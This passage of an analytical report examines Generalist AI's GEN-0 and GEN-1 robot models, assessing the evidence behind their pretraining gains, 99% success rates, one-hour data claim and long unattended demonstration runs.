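The second score, reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, partly corrects this. The software draws several predictions from the policy for the same moment and compares their probability under the policy with their probability under a bell curve centred on the recorded movement. Predictions far from the recording raise the score, and variety among them lowers it. In the phone example, Generalist's formula gives about 0.43 to the policy that picks a side and 0.50 to the midpoint policy, so the ranking reverses.

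The eight datasets produced similar results. Generalist averaged the scores within three groups of tasks, covering dexterity, practical applications and generalisation. In each group, the worst dataset's prediction error was 4 to 5% above the best one's. For reverse KL, the gap was 7 to 13%. With the illustrative exponent of 0.2, closing the largest gap in prediction error would take about 25% more data. Generalist reports no repeated runs or margins of error, so some of the differences may be chance.

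Generalist concludes that data quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published scores cannot support that comparison because it does not state how much data each mixture contained. Mixtures can also rank differently on prediction error and reverse KL. One partner's combination of free and partly specified activities had the highest prediction error on dexterity and applications, but the lowest reverse KL on applications and generalisation.

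Generalist says that models with low prediction error and low reverse KL tend to do better with ordinary fine-tuning. It says models with high prediction error and low reverse KL tend to spread their predictions over several possible actions, which can help later reinforcement learning. By this account, the model with the lowest prediction error is not always the best starting point.

### From prediction error to a working robot

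Held-out tests do not measure how small errors add up when a robot performs a task. If packing a phone took 60 short movements, each with a 1% chance of a mistake from which the robot could not recover, the robot would succeed 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). Cutting the chance of a mistake by 12%, to 0.88%, would raise success to only 59%, while cutting it to 0.1% would raise success to 94%. GEN-0's curves show prediction error, which is different from the chance of such a mistake, so this calculation cannot be made from the curves alone.

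Several groups have compared prediction error directly with success on robots. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) ran 930 trials in which a low-cost arm had to put a ball in a basket. With more demonstrations, every type of policy had lower error and succeeded more often. But ranking the types by error gave almost the exact reverse of ranking them by success. The type with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials, and in 96% of its trials the arm never moved. Error on held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the person in the recording always moves.

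The reversal arose partly because Cowling scored the policies over different lengths of movement. For one policy that often failed to start, prediction error tracked success well once he counted only the trials in which the arm moved. But among models of the same type trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not show which would do better.

*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared error with success for 27 policies in simulation. The rank correlation between the two, which can range from −1 to +1, was −0.61 overall, so policies with lower error tended to succeed more often. But among five policies that differed only in the amount of training data, the correlation was +0.90, so those with lower error tended to succeed less often.

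Huang and colleagues attribute this to averaging the error. A robot can carry a bottle through the air along many paths, and this long phase dominates the average even though success depends on the brief grasp. When they measured error only at such critical moments and allowed for the way the robot carries out its predictions, the overall correlation improved to −0.87, and the correlation for the five policies became −0.70. This is a reason for caution about GEN-0, because Generalist also varied the amount of data and averaged the error. However, five policies is a small sample, and Huang and colleagues varied the amount of data in the main training set rather than in an earlier pretraining phase.

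More elaborate measurements do not necessarily track a robot's success. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) evaluated 281 policies in about 1,700 trials of picking up and inserting a network plug. They also calculated 67 measures from held-out recordings. Only five reliably tracked successful insertion, and only within one family of policies. All five described how smooth and direct the predicted movement was. None of the 67 tracked whether the robot picked up the plug.

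Other evidence favours Generalist. In *EgoScale* (2026) and *UniWAM* (2026), prediction error fell and robot performance rose as pretraining data grew. These studies resemble GEN-0's experiment more closely than comparisons between unrelated types of policy do. GEN-0's success rates on robots also rose with more pretraining. It is therefore reasonable to expect that lower error within one family of models usually means better robot performance. The size of the improvement is harder to predict, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that the evidence does not yet establish a dependable link between error and success.

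The gain also depends on how much precision the task requires. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) studied three tasks, including peg insertion. Failure rates fell as a power law with the number of demonstrations, but the number needed for a given success rate rose steeply with the precision required. The same fall in average error could matter much less for dropping blocks into a bin than for fitting a phone under the lip of its case.

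## Robot trials with and without pretraining

Unlike prediction error, a trial on a real robot measures whether the robot completes the task. It can also show what pretraining contributes if the developer trains several models on the same task data and varies only the amount of pretraining. Generalist published robot trials with GEN-0 in November 2025 and with GEN-1 five months later.

### GEN-0's blind trials

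Generalist AI took GEN-0 models pretrained on different amounts of data, post-trained them for the same tasks and compared them on robots in blind A/B evaluations. In a blind test, the person running the robot does not know which model is in control. Otherwise, a tester who expects one model to win could unintentionally favor it when choosing the angle at which to lay a phone for a packing task, deciding when a stuck robot has failed or judging whether a loosely seated phone counts as packed.

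After post-training on 5.6 hours of task data, models with more pretraining succeeded more often on average. The company tested several amounts of pretraining, so one badly trained baseline could not easily explain the trend. It plotted each average with its standard error, an estimate of how much the average would vary across repeats of the trials. The pretraining data and the task data came from different people and places, so the gains could not have come from memorising the test rooms during pretraining.

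GEN-0's success rate peaked at 99% in certain cases, with models that combined the full pretraining dataset with all of the available task data, more than 550 hours. Pretraining made 5.6 hours of task data, 1% of that total, more useful, but using all of the task data still improved the result.

Generalist does not make clear whether these hours cover one task or all the tasks together. A combined total seems more likely, because 550 hours would be an unusually large amount to record for one task. Generalist also reports success averaged over tasks, and in the offline experiments in the same post it trained each model on 16 sets of tasks at once. However, it calls the data "task-specific", which suggests a single task. If the robot trials used the same 16 sets in equal shares, 5.6 hours would give each set 21 minutes, and 550 hours would give each about 34 hours.

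The 5.6 hours of data in GEN-0's low-data test may be for each task or shared across tasks, which makes it hard to tell how much GEN-1 improved on GEN-0. If each task had 5.6 hours, GEN-0 used more than five times the hour that Generalist reports for GEN-1. If the tasks shared them, GEN-0 had less than half an hour for each. Generalist also does not say whether people recorded this data on robots or with handheld grippers, whereas GEN-1's hour includes only robot data.

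### Success rates on three tasks

For GEN-1, Generalist AI reported success rates for three models: a version of GEN-0 trained only on the task, the pretrained GEN-0 and GEN-1.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Mean of the three tasks | 19% | 64% | 99% |

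The company's headline averages match the means in the last row. For the unpretrained model, (2 + 13 + 42) / 3 = 19, and for GEN-0, (50 + 81 + 62) / 3 = 64.3. The averages therefore appear to cover only three of the six tasks that Generalist showed in long runs. It published no success rates for the older models on the other three tasks, which were folding T-shirts, packing blocks and sorting auto parts into kits.

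In its opening summary, the company writes that GEN-1 reaches 99% "on tasks where previous models achieve 64%". The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) repeated this as the company's claim. The 64% is the score of Generalist's own earlier model, not the level of the whole field. As the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* points out, box folding is the only task with a direct comparison to another company's model. That comparison, with Physical Intelligence's π0, measures speed. The announcement does not show how often a competitor's model would succeed at these tasks with the same data.

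The 99% average also depends on which tasks Generalist chose. The company does not say how many other tasks it tried fell short of this rate. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* asks whether GEN-1 reached 99% on half of the tasks attempted, or only a fifth. If Generalist picked tasks because GEN-1 had mastered them, their average would be close to 99% in either case. The figure shows that such results are possible but cannot predict the result on a new task.

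### What pretraining added

Comparing the two versions of GEN-0 gives the best evidence in the announcement that pretraining helps. Generalist describes the weaker model as a from-scratch version of GEN-0 and calls the comparisons "apples-to-apples". If the two versions had the same design, task data and training, the difference in their success rates comes from pretraining. That difference was 48 percentage points for vacuum servicing, 68 for box folding and 20 for phone packing.

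The company gives no trial counts or margins of error for these rates, and it does not say whether the trials were blind. The percentages give some indication of the number of trials, assuming the company scored each attempt as a success or failure and rounded to the nearest whole number. A model that succeeds only once needs about 40 attempts to score 2%, and one that fails only once needs at least 67 to score 99%. Generalist sometimes writes "99%+", however, so it may use 99% for runs with no failures.

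If each model made 40 attempts, the gains in vacuum servicing and box folding would be far too large to be chance, with a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way. The 20-point gain in phone packing is less certain. Its plausible range would run from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 41 with 40 attempts per model, and from a gain of 6 to a gain of 34 with 100. These ranges cover only chance variation between attempts. Two training runs with the same data can also produce policies of different quality, and Generalist does not say whether it trained each model more than once.

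The unpretrained model did best on phone packing, although the task demands precision. This may be because the phones and cases varied little in position, so the recordings covered most of the situations the robot encountered. Vacuum servicing may have involved more steps or more variety. Generalist has not published enough about the set-ups to test this explanation. Results varied so much between tasks that the average gain of 45 points is a poor guide to what pretraining would add elsewhere.

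The unpretrained model may also have been a weak baseline. GEN-0's design suits an enormous dataset, and a large network that starts from random weights can easily memorise an hour of recordings without learning to handle anything else. A smaller policy built for scarce data might have done better. Chi and colleagues' cup policy scored well above 19% with no pretraining on manipulation data. However, it started from a pretrained image network, and its task was probably easier than servicing a vacuum.

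Generalist does not report two details that would help readers judge how fair the baseline was. The first is how many gradient steps each model was trained for. A model with random weights usually needs many more steps than a pretrained one, so stopping both after the same number would put the baseline at a disadvantage. The second is whether the baseline kept the roughly 1% of parameters that the company does not train from scratch. If it did not, part of the gap would come from those parameters and not from the recordings of people at work.

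Despite these doubts, gains of 48 and 68 points are hard to explain without a real benefit from pretraining. They also fit the blind GEN-0 trials, in which success rose with the amount of pretraining data. It is still unknown how much better pretraining is than the best available alternative.

### Why GEN-1 did better than GEN-0

Generalist AI says it had spent more than a year experimenting with ideas from VLAs, world models and other approaches. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, it changed the amount of data and computing power, the training methods and the way the finished model runs. It also made the robot's controls smoother and more precise. The rise from 64% to 99% therefore reflects all these changes combined, and the larger corpus may account for much of it or very little.

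Reinforcement learning could be especially important for reliability. Practice on the robot exposes mistakes that the demonstrations don't cover, and training can then make them rarer. Suppose GEN-0 fails in 19 of 100 attempts to fold a box, and 15 of those failures come from the cardboard slipping in the same way. Correcting that slip would raise success from 81% to 96% with no change to the pretraining data. Generalist has not published a breakdown of failures, so this example only illustrates how post-training could produce a large gain.

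Generalist describes the GEN-0 models in this comparison as fine-tuned on the tasks, and lists reinforcement learning and human guidance among the innovations in GEN-1. This suggests that GEN-0 did not receive the same treatment after pretraining, although the company does not say so directly. It also does not say whether it reran GEN-0 on the robots and control software used for GEN-1. If it reused older results, improvements to the control software would add to GEN-1's apparent advantage.

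### Comparisons that would separate the causes

A fuller experiment would combine each kind of pretraining with each kind of post-training. The three published averages fill half of the combinations:

| Pretraining | GEN-0's task training and software | GEN-1's full post-training and software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | Not published |
| GEN-0 | 64% | Not published |
| GEN-1 | Not published | 99% |

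The most important missing result for the one-hour claim is the success rate of a model with no pretraining but with GEN-1's full post-training. If that model succeeded 95% of the time, reinforcement learning and the other new methods could produce high reliability almost by themselves, and the half-million hours of pretraining data would matter much less for these tasks. If it succeeded only 25% of the time, the new methods would depend on pretraining. The published figures are compatible with either result.

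The success rates for individual tasks suggest that practice could make up for a lack of pretraining more on some tasks than on others. Reinforcement learning builds on successful attempts, so a robot that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. If each attempt took a minute, the unpretrained model would service a vacuum successfully about once in an hour of practice, while GEN-0 would succeed 30 times. On that task, pretraining would be valuable mainly because it makes practice productive. In phone packing, the unpretrained model would succeed about 25 times, against 37 for GEN-0, so practice might eventually bring it close to the pretrained model. Human guidance could also help a weak model by correcting it mid-attempt.

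Testing GEN-1's pretrained model with GEN-0's task training would show how much the newer pretraining contributes, and testing GEN-0's pretrained model with the newer methods would show how much those methods contribute. Generalist AI seems to have built something close to the second combination. In a note to the phone-packing results, the company says it had shown a GEN-0 pretrained model with "additional advances since November 2025" on a similar task at GTC, NVIDIA's conference. The note dates the demonstration to March 2025, presumably a mistake for March 2026. The company does not list the advances or give a success rate for that model. If the model's success rate was well above 62%, much of the later gain in phone packing would have been possible without new pretraining.

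These comparisons would cost little compared with the original pretraining, because the base models already exist and each combination needs only task training and robot time. Practising with the unpretrained model could be expensive if it often dropped or jammed objects. Phone packing would be a practical place to start, since that model already succeeded at it 42% of the time.

### Matching GEN-0 with a tenth of the data

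The success rates above compare how well the models perform. Generalist also compares how much data they need to perform equally well. It says that "in some tests" GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data and fine-tuning steps.

A developer could measure data efficiency by fine-tuning GEN-0 and GEN-1 on several amounts of data, such as half an hour, one hour, five hours and ten hours, and running each resulting policy on the robot. If GEN-1 succeeded as often with one hour of data as GEN-0 did with ten, it would be ten times as data-efficient at that success rate. Even if GEN-1 needed only a tenth of the data to reach 64%, it might need more than a tenth to reach 99%, because the last failures often come from rare situations that a small dataset may not include.

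The claim could provide cleaner evidence about pretraining than the rise from 64% to 99%. It refers to fine-tuning steps, which suggests that Generalist compared the two base models using ordinary fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. In that case, the saving would come from the newer pretraining, which includes more data, more computing power and better methods. If GEN-1 also used the other new techniques, the comparison, like the success rates, would not isolate the effect of pretraining.

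The reduction in fine-tuning steps partly follows from the reduction in data. If the batch size stays the same, a model that takes a tenth of the steps on a tenth of the data trains on each example as many times as before. The developer still saves computing time, but the two tenfold reductions are not independent evidence of faster learning.

Checking the claim would require several facts that Generalist AI leaves out:

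- The tasks, and how many tests showed a smaller saving or none. "Some tests" could mean most of them or a favorable few.
- The actual amounts of data. Going from 100 hours to 10 would be less useful to a customer than going from 10 hours to one.
- The measure of performance. "Comparable performance" could refer to success on robots or to prediction error.
- The number of trials and the margin of error.

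The margin of error matters especially for claims that two models perform equally well. If each model succeeded in 32 of 50 trials, both would have an observed success rate of 64%, but their true rates could still plausibly differ by as much as 19 points in either direction. Running few trials makes it easier to conclude that two models match and harder to establish that one improves on the other.

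The company's later posts do not give these details. In August 2026, Generalist AI wrote that learning new tasks took less data and compute as pretraining continued, but it published no further trials of GEN-1 against GEN-0. It reported the spread of GEN-1.5's success rates across 10 tasks, which is more detail than it gave for GEN-1. Generalist's *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* measured how much fine-tuning GEN-1 for new tools changed its weights. The changes ranged from 2.5% to 11.4% of the weights' overall size, and a power screwdriver required a larger change than tongs. The post has no success rates, so these measurements cannot show how well the adapted models worked or how much data they saved.

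### The lack of outside tests

No independent group appears to have published a test of GEN-1. Generalist AI made the model available to early-access partners when it announced GEN-1, but none seems to have released results. In early December 2026, the company's research page listed no technical report on GEN-1 and no repeat of the comparison with GEN-0.

The closest thing to an outside account is a July press release from Elite Robots (2026), a hardware partner that says it worked with Generalist on data collection and on validating the model with its robot arms. It described GEN-1's long runs of packing blocks and folding boxes as "flawless". But Elite Robots sells the arms, and it credits the data in the release to Generalist's own announcement. The release adds no new measurement of success or data efficiency.

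An outside evaluator could test GEN-1 without access to its weights or training data. The evaluator could choose the tasks, give each developer the same hour of robot data, and run the finished policies without telling the testers which was which. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) uses a similar approach for language models that control a simulated humanoid. Each model practises every task for five episodes, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. A version for robot policies would have to allow fine-tuning on demonstrations. The test would also show how often one hour of data is enough, because the evaluator would choose the tasks before seeing any results.

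## What the hour of robot data includes and leaves out

The hour in Generalist's claim refers to the amount of recorded data, not the set-up time. Digitec, a Swiss online retailer with its own news section, blurred the two when it wrote that GEN-1 is "ready for use after one hour of adaptation". An hour of usable recordings takes longer than an hour to make. The developer must then train the model, test it on the robot and correct what goes wrong.

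The available information about this other work comes from two interviews with staff, two company posts and some trade-show coverage. These sources describe individual set-ups, not controlled trials.

### What the April announcement counts

Generalist AI says reinforcement learning and human guidance improved performance on individual tasks. Its April 2026 announcement doesn't give the amount of either, or of the human task data, computing time or engineering work involved.

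It is unclear from Generalist's announcement whether the hour includes the robot's own practice. Recordings of a robot's attempts at a task during reinforcement learning are also robot data. Generalist says GEN-1 learned from experience to work faster than its demonstrations, packing a phone in 15.5 seconds and folding a box in 12.1. Even at those final speeds, with no time spent resetting the objects, the robot could pack only 232 phones or fold 297 boxes in an hour. If demonstrations took up half the hour, it had at most 116 attempts to get better at packing phones. Generalist would have had good reason to advertise such fast improvement, so it seems more likely that the hour covers only the demonstrations and that practice was additional.

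It is also unclear whether GEN-1 trained on human recordings of the task in addition to the hour of robot data. Generalist writes that GEN-1 adapts to the robot and the task simultaneously, which suggests that the model had not trained on such recordings earlier. But engineers could have mixed human and robot recordings in a single round of training, in which case the hour would include only the robot recordings.

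Generalist may also have been familiar with some of these tasks before it recorded the final hour. Andrew Barry told Automated that the company takes its benchmarks from work people already pay for. It has brought partners' tasks into its offices, sometimes with the partners' own parts, trained models on them and used the results to guide its research. If April's tasks were among them, engineers had probably already learned which recordings help and which cause problems, so a newcomer's first hour of data on the same task would be less useful.

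Barry describes a robot that had to push a hose into a foam pad. The original recordings lacked an action that the job turned out to need, so he spent about two hours repeating that action and trained a model overnight. The next day the robot performed it. He calls this "programming via data collection". He does not say whether he recorded on a robot or with a handheld gripper. The advertised hour counts only robot data, so this fix would have taken about twice that amount if he recorded on a robot, and none of it would count if he used a handheld gripper.

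The amount of data needed also depends on how well the robot has to perform. In November 2025, Generalist AI described using its scaling laws to estimate how much more data a partner's task would need to reach a given level of performance.

### Fitting GEN-1 to new tools

Samantha Castellanos, the Generalist engineer whom Mitchell interviewed in August 2026, gives the fullest account of the work behind a new skill. She describes fitting GEN-1 to the new end effectors the company showed in July, such as a tape dispenser and a power screwdriver. Her figures do not cover the six tasks from April.

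Castellanos says the company first recorded people doing each task in its Boston and California offices. The recordings ranged from two hours, for a vegetable peeler, to about 80 hours. Engineers trained GEN-1 on this human data alone, then ran the resulting model on a robot and collected between four and about 80 more minutes of data there.

Every tool therefore needed more human task data than robot data. Castellanos gives only the ends of each range, so the ratio for most tools is unknown, but it must lie between 1.5 to 1 (two hours of human data to 80 minutes of robot data) and 1,200 to 1 (80 hours to four minutes).

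If Generalist prepared April's tasks in the same way, the hour of robot data may have followed many hours of handheld recording. A shared method is plausible because the longest robot phase for a tool, about 80 minutes, is close to April's hour, but Generalist has not confirmed one. Folding a box with the standard gripper may need less human task data than using a screwdriver, because pretraining probably included far more data from that gripper.

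This affects how to read progress toward Generalist AI's goal of reducing X, the robot data a task needs. A developer can reduce X by using a model that learns more from each recording, or by collecting data with handheld grippers instead of robots. The second method saves robot time but adds hours of human recording that X does not include.

The tape dispenser needed the least robot data. Castellanos collected about 50 "perfect episodes" on the robot, totalling four minutes, and the resulting model could use the dispenser up to ten times in a row. She says the task took about a second, but the episodes averaged about five seconds, so they probably include some movement before and after.

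The four minutes may also leave out failed attempts. If the human-trained model did the task cleanly half the time, Castellanos would have needed 100 attempts to get 50 perfect ones, plus time to reset the dispenser after each. Discarding the failures makes sense, since Generalist's robots have copied mistakes from their training data. But four minutes of data can then take much more than four minutes to collect on the robot.

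Ten successes in a row is also a much lower standard than April's. GEN-1 packed phones more than 100 times in a row. A policy that succeeds 93% of the time has roughly an even chance of succeeding ten times in a row. At 80%, the chance is about one in nine, so the policy would probably still manage such a run if engineers let it keep trying. The tape dispenser shows how quickly a very short task can start working, but not that four minutes can produce 99% reliability.

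The power screwdriver, the first tool the team tried, did not work at first. Castellanos concluded that she had not trained the model long enough, so she ran more gradient steps, and the screwdriver then worked "really well". She mentions no additional recordings, so the model seems to have needed more computation, which hours of data do not measure. The fix also depended on an engineer who recognised the cause. Someone less familiar with the model might have spent days recording more data or given up on the tool.

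### Why a short robot phase may be enough

Generalist has not explained in detail why minutes of robot data are enough after hours of human task data. One likely reason is that the handheld device and the robot gripper are so alike that human recordings already show roughly what the robot will see and where its gripper should go next. This interpretation fits the results from UMI, whose cup policy worked reliably on a robot despite being trained without any robot data.

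If this explanation is right, the robot data mainly corrects for the arm's joint limits, control delays and small differences in camera angle. These change little between attempts, so a model could learn them from a few dozen examples. Learning how tape behaves under tension takes more varied examples, which the human recordings can supply without taking up robot time.

Running the human-trained model on the robot also produces recordings of successful attempts from positions that a human demonstrator might never reach. If the model tends to arrive a centimetre too far to the left, for example, the recordings include successful attempts from there. Keeping only perfect episodes limits this benefit because it excludes the positions from which the robot could not finish the job. Castellanos says GEN-1's general training already gives it some ability to recover, even when the recordings for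 a task contain no examples of recovery.

This explanation may not apply to April's results. If there was no human data for those tasks, the model had to learn both the task and how to control the arm from the hour of robot data, and pretraining must have contributed more than is needed to explain the tool experiments.

Generalist could separate these contributions by training one model on the human recordings, another on the robot recordings and a third on both, then comparing their success rates. It has already built the first model for each tool, because it used those models to collect the robot data, but it has not published their success rates.

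### How far the weights moved

Generalist also measured how much each tool changed the model. Generalist compares the pretrained weights, W₀, with the weights after fine-tuning on a tool, W_ft. The difference is the task update:

ΔW = W_ft − W₀

The company reports the size of this update in "relative parameter norm", which normally means:

relative change = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W₀‖

The norm, written ‖W‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A toy model with two weights, 3 and 4, has a norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. If fine-tuning changes the weights to 3.3 and 4.4, the update has a norm of 0.5 and the relative change is 10% (0.5 / 5). The range of 2.5% to 11.4% for GEN-1's new tools is measured the same way.

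Generalist treats the number as a sign of how new a tool is to the model, and also looks at which parts of the model changed. Together, these can reveal gaps in the pretraining data. Training on whisks changed the weights that process sensor readings far more than training on peelers did. The company suggests that the model had to learn to see the whisk's thin wires, and concludes that it should record more tools of that kind.

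The size of the weight change is less useful as a measure of how much work a tool takes, because weights generally change more when an engineer trains for more steps or makes each step larger, whatever the tool. The power screwdriver changed the weights more than tongs did, but Castellanos also had to train for longer on the screwdriver, so the extra steps may explain part of the difference. The company does not say whether it used the same number of steps for every tool, and the amount of human task data varied by a factor of 40.

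Generalist AI reports that ten gradient steps on five minutes of data changed the weights of a later model, GEN-1.5, by less than 0.15%. That is under a sixteenth of the smallest change from fitting GEN-1 to a tool. The models and tasks differ, but the gap suggests that fitting GEN-1 to the tools took substantial retraining.

In another test, staff swapped the end effector while the robot was working, and the same model found a new way to reach the goal. Generalist attributes this to training on mixed data, which forces the model to take account of the tool in view. The company gives no success rate for the swap. If Generalist trained one model on several tools together, recordings of each tool may also have improved the model's use of the others. The peeler's two hours would then understate the data behind its performance.

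### Demonstrations on unfamiliar robots

Two trade shows provide evidence about a different part of the work, getting a model to run on a new arm. The first was NVIDIA's GTC conference in March 2026, where Generalist gave its first public live demonstration. It used GEN-0, shortly before releasing GEN-1.

According to Generalist's *The Real Breakthrough Behind Our GTC Demo*, the company agreed about a month before the conference to use a robot its staff had never seen, with Universal Robots arms on a mobile base. The task was to pack a box with closely fitting parts without crumpling the paper and cardboard. The robot was packing boxes two days after it arrived in Boston. Staff then shipped it to California, where it packed its first box within a day. They spent three full working days on final preparation before sending it to the conference.

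The two days are elapsed time, which is fast for an unfamiliar robot, but Generalist does not say how much data the task took. The platform had not existed before, so the first working version can have used at most 48 hours of data from it, and probably used much less. In the month or so beforehand, staff could also have recorded people doing the task or used other robots.

The task may not have been new to Generalist AI, which calls it similar to phone packing, one of its test tasks for GEN-0. The timeline is therefore better evidence of how long it takes to move a skill to a new robot than of how long it takes to learn one from scratch.

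The move to the exhibition hall apparently required no further data. Generalist says the robot performed exactly as it had in the offices and ran throughout the show's opening hours. Barry told Automated that tasks also transfer between the company's two offices without extra recordings. When a visitor asked what would happen with the lights off, staff switched them off, and he says nobody could see a difference in the robot's work. These accounts suggest that moving a task to a different room requires little extra data, although Generalist gives no success rates for the different locations.

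In June 2026, GEN-1 appeared at Automate, a trade show in Chicago. According to Mitchell, Universal Robots arms folded boxes there and Flexiv arms repaired robot vacuums. Both jobs resemble tasks from April, so they add little evidence about learning new tasks, but they do show the company's models working on arms from two manufacturers. Tech Briefs (2026) identifies the Universal Robots arms as a pair of UR12e robots, a different type from the UR7e arms at GTC, but does not give the amount of data used for the demonstration.

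According to Machine Design's *The AI Trainer, the Generalist and the Cable Inserter* (2026), the Universal Robots demonstration at the same show reflected "hundreds of hours of operator-guided input", which appears to conflict with the one-hour claim. If this meant robot data for one task, it would be hundreds of times the advertised amount. Hundreds of hours of handheld recordings of the task would be compatible with an hour of robot data, but would exceed the range Castellanos gave for the tools. The figure cannot describe pretraining, which used far more data.

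The magazine may also have confused two systems. Its guide worked for Teradyne Robotics, the parent company of Universal Robots, and had just shown a separate product in which operators move a robot's arms by hand to record training data. The article presents Generalist's demonstration as another example of that approach. The phrase is therefore weak evidence against the one-hour figure. Generalist could settle the question by publishing the human task data for box folding.

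### Everything a new task needs

A customer with suitable robot arms would also have to do some work to connect them to the model, because Generalist runs its models on its own computer. Castellanos told Mitchell that some customers already own arms and want only the model, while others want Generalist to supply everything.

Testing also takes robot time. At GEN-1's speed, folding 200 boxes takes at least 40 minutes, not counting the time between boxes. An engineer who finds a fault and retrains the model may have to repeat the run, so testing could easily take more robot time than recording the hour of data did.

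The table lists the requirements for April's tasks and July's tools separately.

| Requirement | April's six tasks | July's new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, shared by all tasks | Known: more than 500,000 hours | Known: more than 500,000 hours |
| Robot data | Known: about one hour per task | Known: four to about 80 minutes |
| Human task data | Undisclosed, including whether there was any | Known: two to about 80 hours |
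| Failed or discarded recordings | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Reinforcement learning on the robot | Known to be part of GEN-1's training; amount undisclosed | Undisclosed, including whether there was any |
| Human guidance | Known to be part of GEN-1's training; amount undisclosed | Undisclosed, including whether there was any |
| Computing time for post-training | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; the screwdriver needed a second, longer run |
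| Engineering time | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Robot installation and integration | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Testing time | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

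## Reliability, speed and recovery in long unattended runs

Generalist AI's evidence that GEN-1 keeps working after adaptation is a set of videos in which the model repeats six tasks without human help: sorting auto parts into kits for more than an hour, folding 86 T-shirts, servicing more than 200 robot vacuums, packing more than 1,800 blocks, folding more than 200 boxes and packing more than 100 phones. At least four of the long videos play at 50 times normal speed, so the hour of kitting takes 72 seconds to watch. Viewers can see that the robot kept going, but they would struggle to check each finished kit.

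### What an unbroken run proves

A policy can complete a long run without failing and still have a failure rate well above zero. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed n times in a row with probability pⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For the 86 T-shirts, this gives 0.05^(1/86) = 0.966. A policy that failed more than about once in 29 shirts would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the run.

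| Run | Successes in a row | 95% lower bound on success rate | Chance of such a run at a true rate of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitting auto parts | Over an hour; no count | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 96.6% | 42% |
| Packing phones | 100+ | 97.0% | 37% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200+ | 98.5% | 13% |
| Folding boxes | 200+ | 98.5% | 13% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800+ | 99.8% | About 1 in 70 million |

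The block run is much the strongest. The T-shirt and phone runs can barely distinguish a 99% policy from a 98% one.

These are still long runs for robotics research. *Physical AI* notes that 20 successes in 20 trials support a lower bound of only 83.2% on the success rate, using a slightly stricter, two-sided calculation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten points takes about 100 real trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) advises researchers to state the number of trials as well as the percentage. Generalist gives counts for five of its runs, but not for its 99% success rates.

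The long runs are also hard to reconcile with the reported success rates. GEN-1 serviced at least 200 vacuums, folded at least 200 boxes and packed at least 100 phones without a break. If its true success rate on each task were 99%, the chance of all 500 successes would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The true rates may have been higher, which would fit the company's occasional "99%+", or the films may show good stretches from longer recordings.

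Showing only a good stretch can make a policy look much more reliable than it is. A policy that succeeds on 99% of boxes will fold about 650, on average, to get its first streak of 200. That takes a little over two hours at 12.1 seconds a box. A 98% policy would need about 2,800 boxes, or nine and a half hours. But a 99% policy would need billions of blocks to reach 1,800 in a row, so selection could explain the block run only if the policy was much more reliable than 99%. Generalist does not say how it chose the films.

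Attempts within a run are not fully independent either, a problem that *Physical AI* raises about continuous operation. The robot, the lighting and perhaps the batch of cardboard stay the same throughout. If damp cardboard on another day made the flaps harder to fold, folding 200 more boxes on the first day would not reveal it.

A run "without intervention" may also include attempts that a strict judge would count as failures. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) presents a VLA that learns from practice, and includes a film of it assembling and labelling 59 chocolate boxes in a factory without interruption. The technical paper on the same model, *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), reports success rates of about 90% for folding and labelling boxes. At that rate, 59 successes in a row would happen about once in 500 tries. The film and the test can both be accurate, because most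 failures in the test were timeouts, and exceeding a time limit would not interrupt the filmed run. Generalist has not published a time limit or a quality standard for its runs.

A worker may still have to watch the robot even if its true success rate is 99%. At 12.1 seconds a box, a 1% failure rate means a failure about every 20 minutes, or about 24 in eight hours of continuous folding. A person looking after ten such robots would face one about every two minutes. If the success rate were 99.8%, the lower bound for packing blocks, that person would face one about every ten minutes. A failure matters less if the robot throws away a crumpled box, which wastes some cardboard, than if a jam stops the line.

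### How much faster GEN-1 works

Generalist AI reports GEN-1's speed on two tasks. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with roughly 34 seconds for both GEN-0 and π0 on identical boxes. It packs a phone in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0, which implies about 43 seconds for GEN-0. The company describes both results as roughly three times as fast as the state of the art, but Physical Intelligence had released several newer models since π0.

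Timing for boxes starts when the robot touches the cardboard to fold it and stops when the fold is complete. This makes videos from different companies easier to compare, but it excludes fetching the flat sheet and putting the finished box away. Generalist does not say whether 12.1 seconds is an average or a best time, or whether the robot kept that pace during the run of 200. The pace matters because, as *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) argues, success at one speed does not establish success at another.

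The comparison with π∗0.6 is looser because Generalist's similar folding time for that model, about 34 seconds, is for a "comparable but distinct" box. Amin and colleagues also measured a longer job, in which the robot has 600 seconds to pick up a flat sheet, fold it, attach a label and place the box in a crate. The scale on Physical Intelligence's throughput chart ends at 16 successful boxes an hour, which means at least 225 seconds of robot time per success. If folding took 34 of those seconds, cutting it to 12 would shorten the cycle by only about a tenth. Customers pay for the whole cycle, but Generalist has not published a full-cycle time for GEN-1.

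### How a policy can outpace its demonstrations

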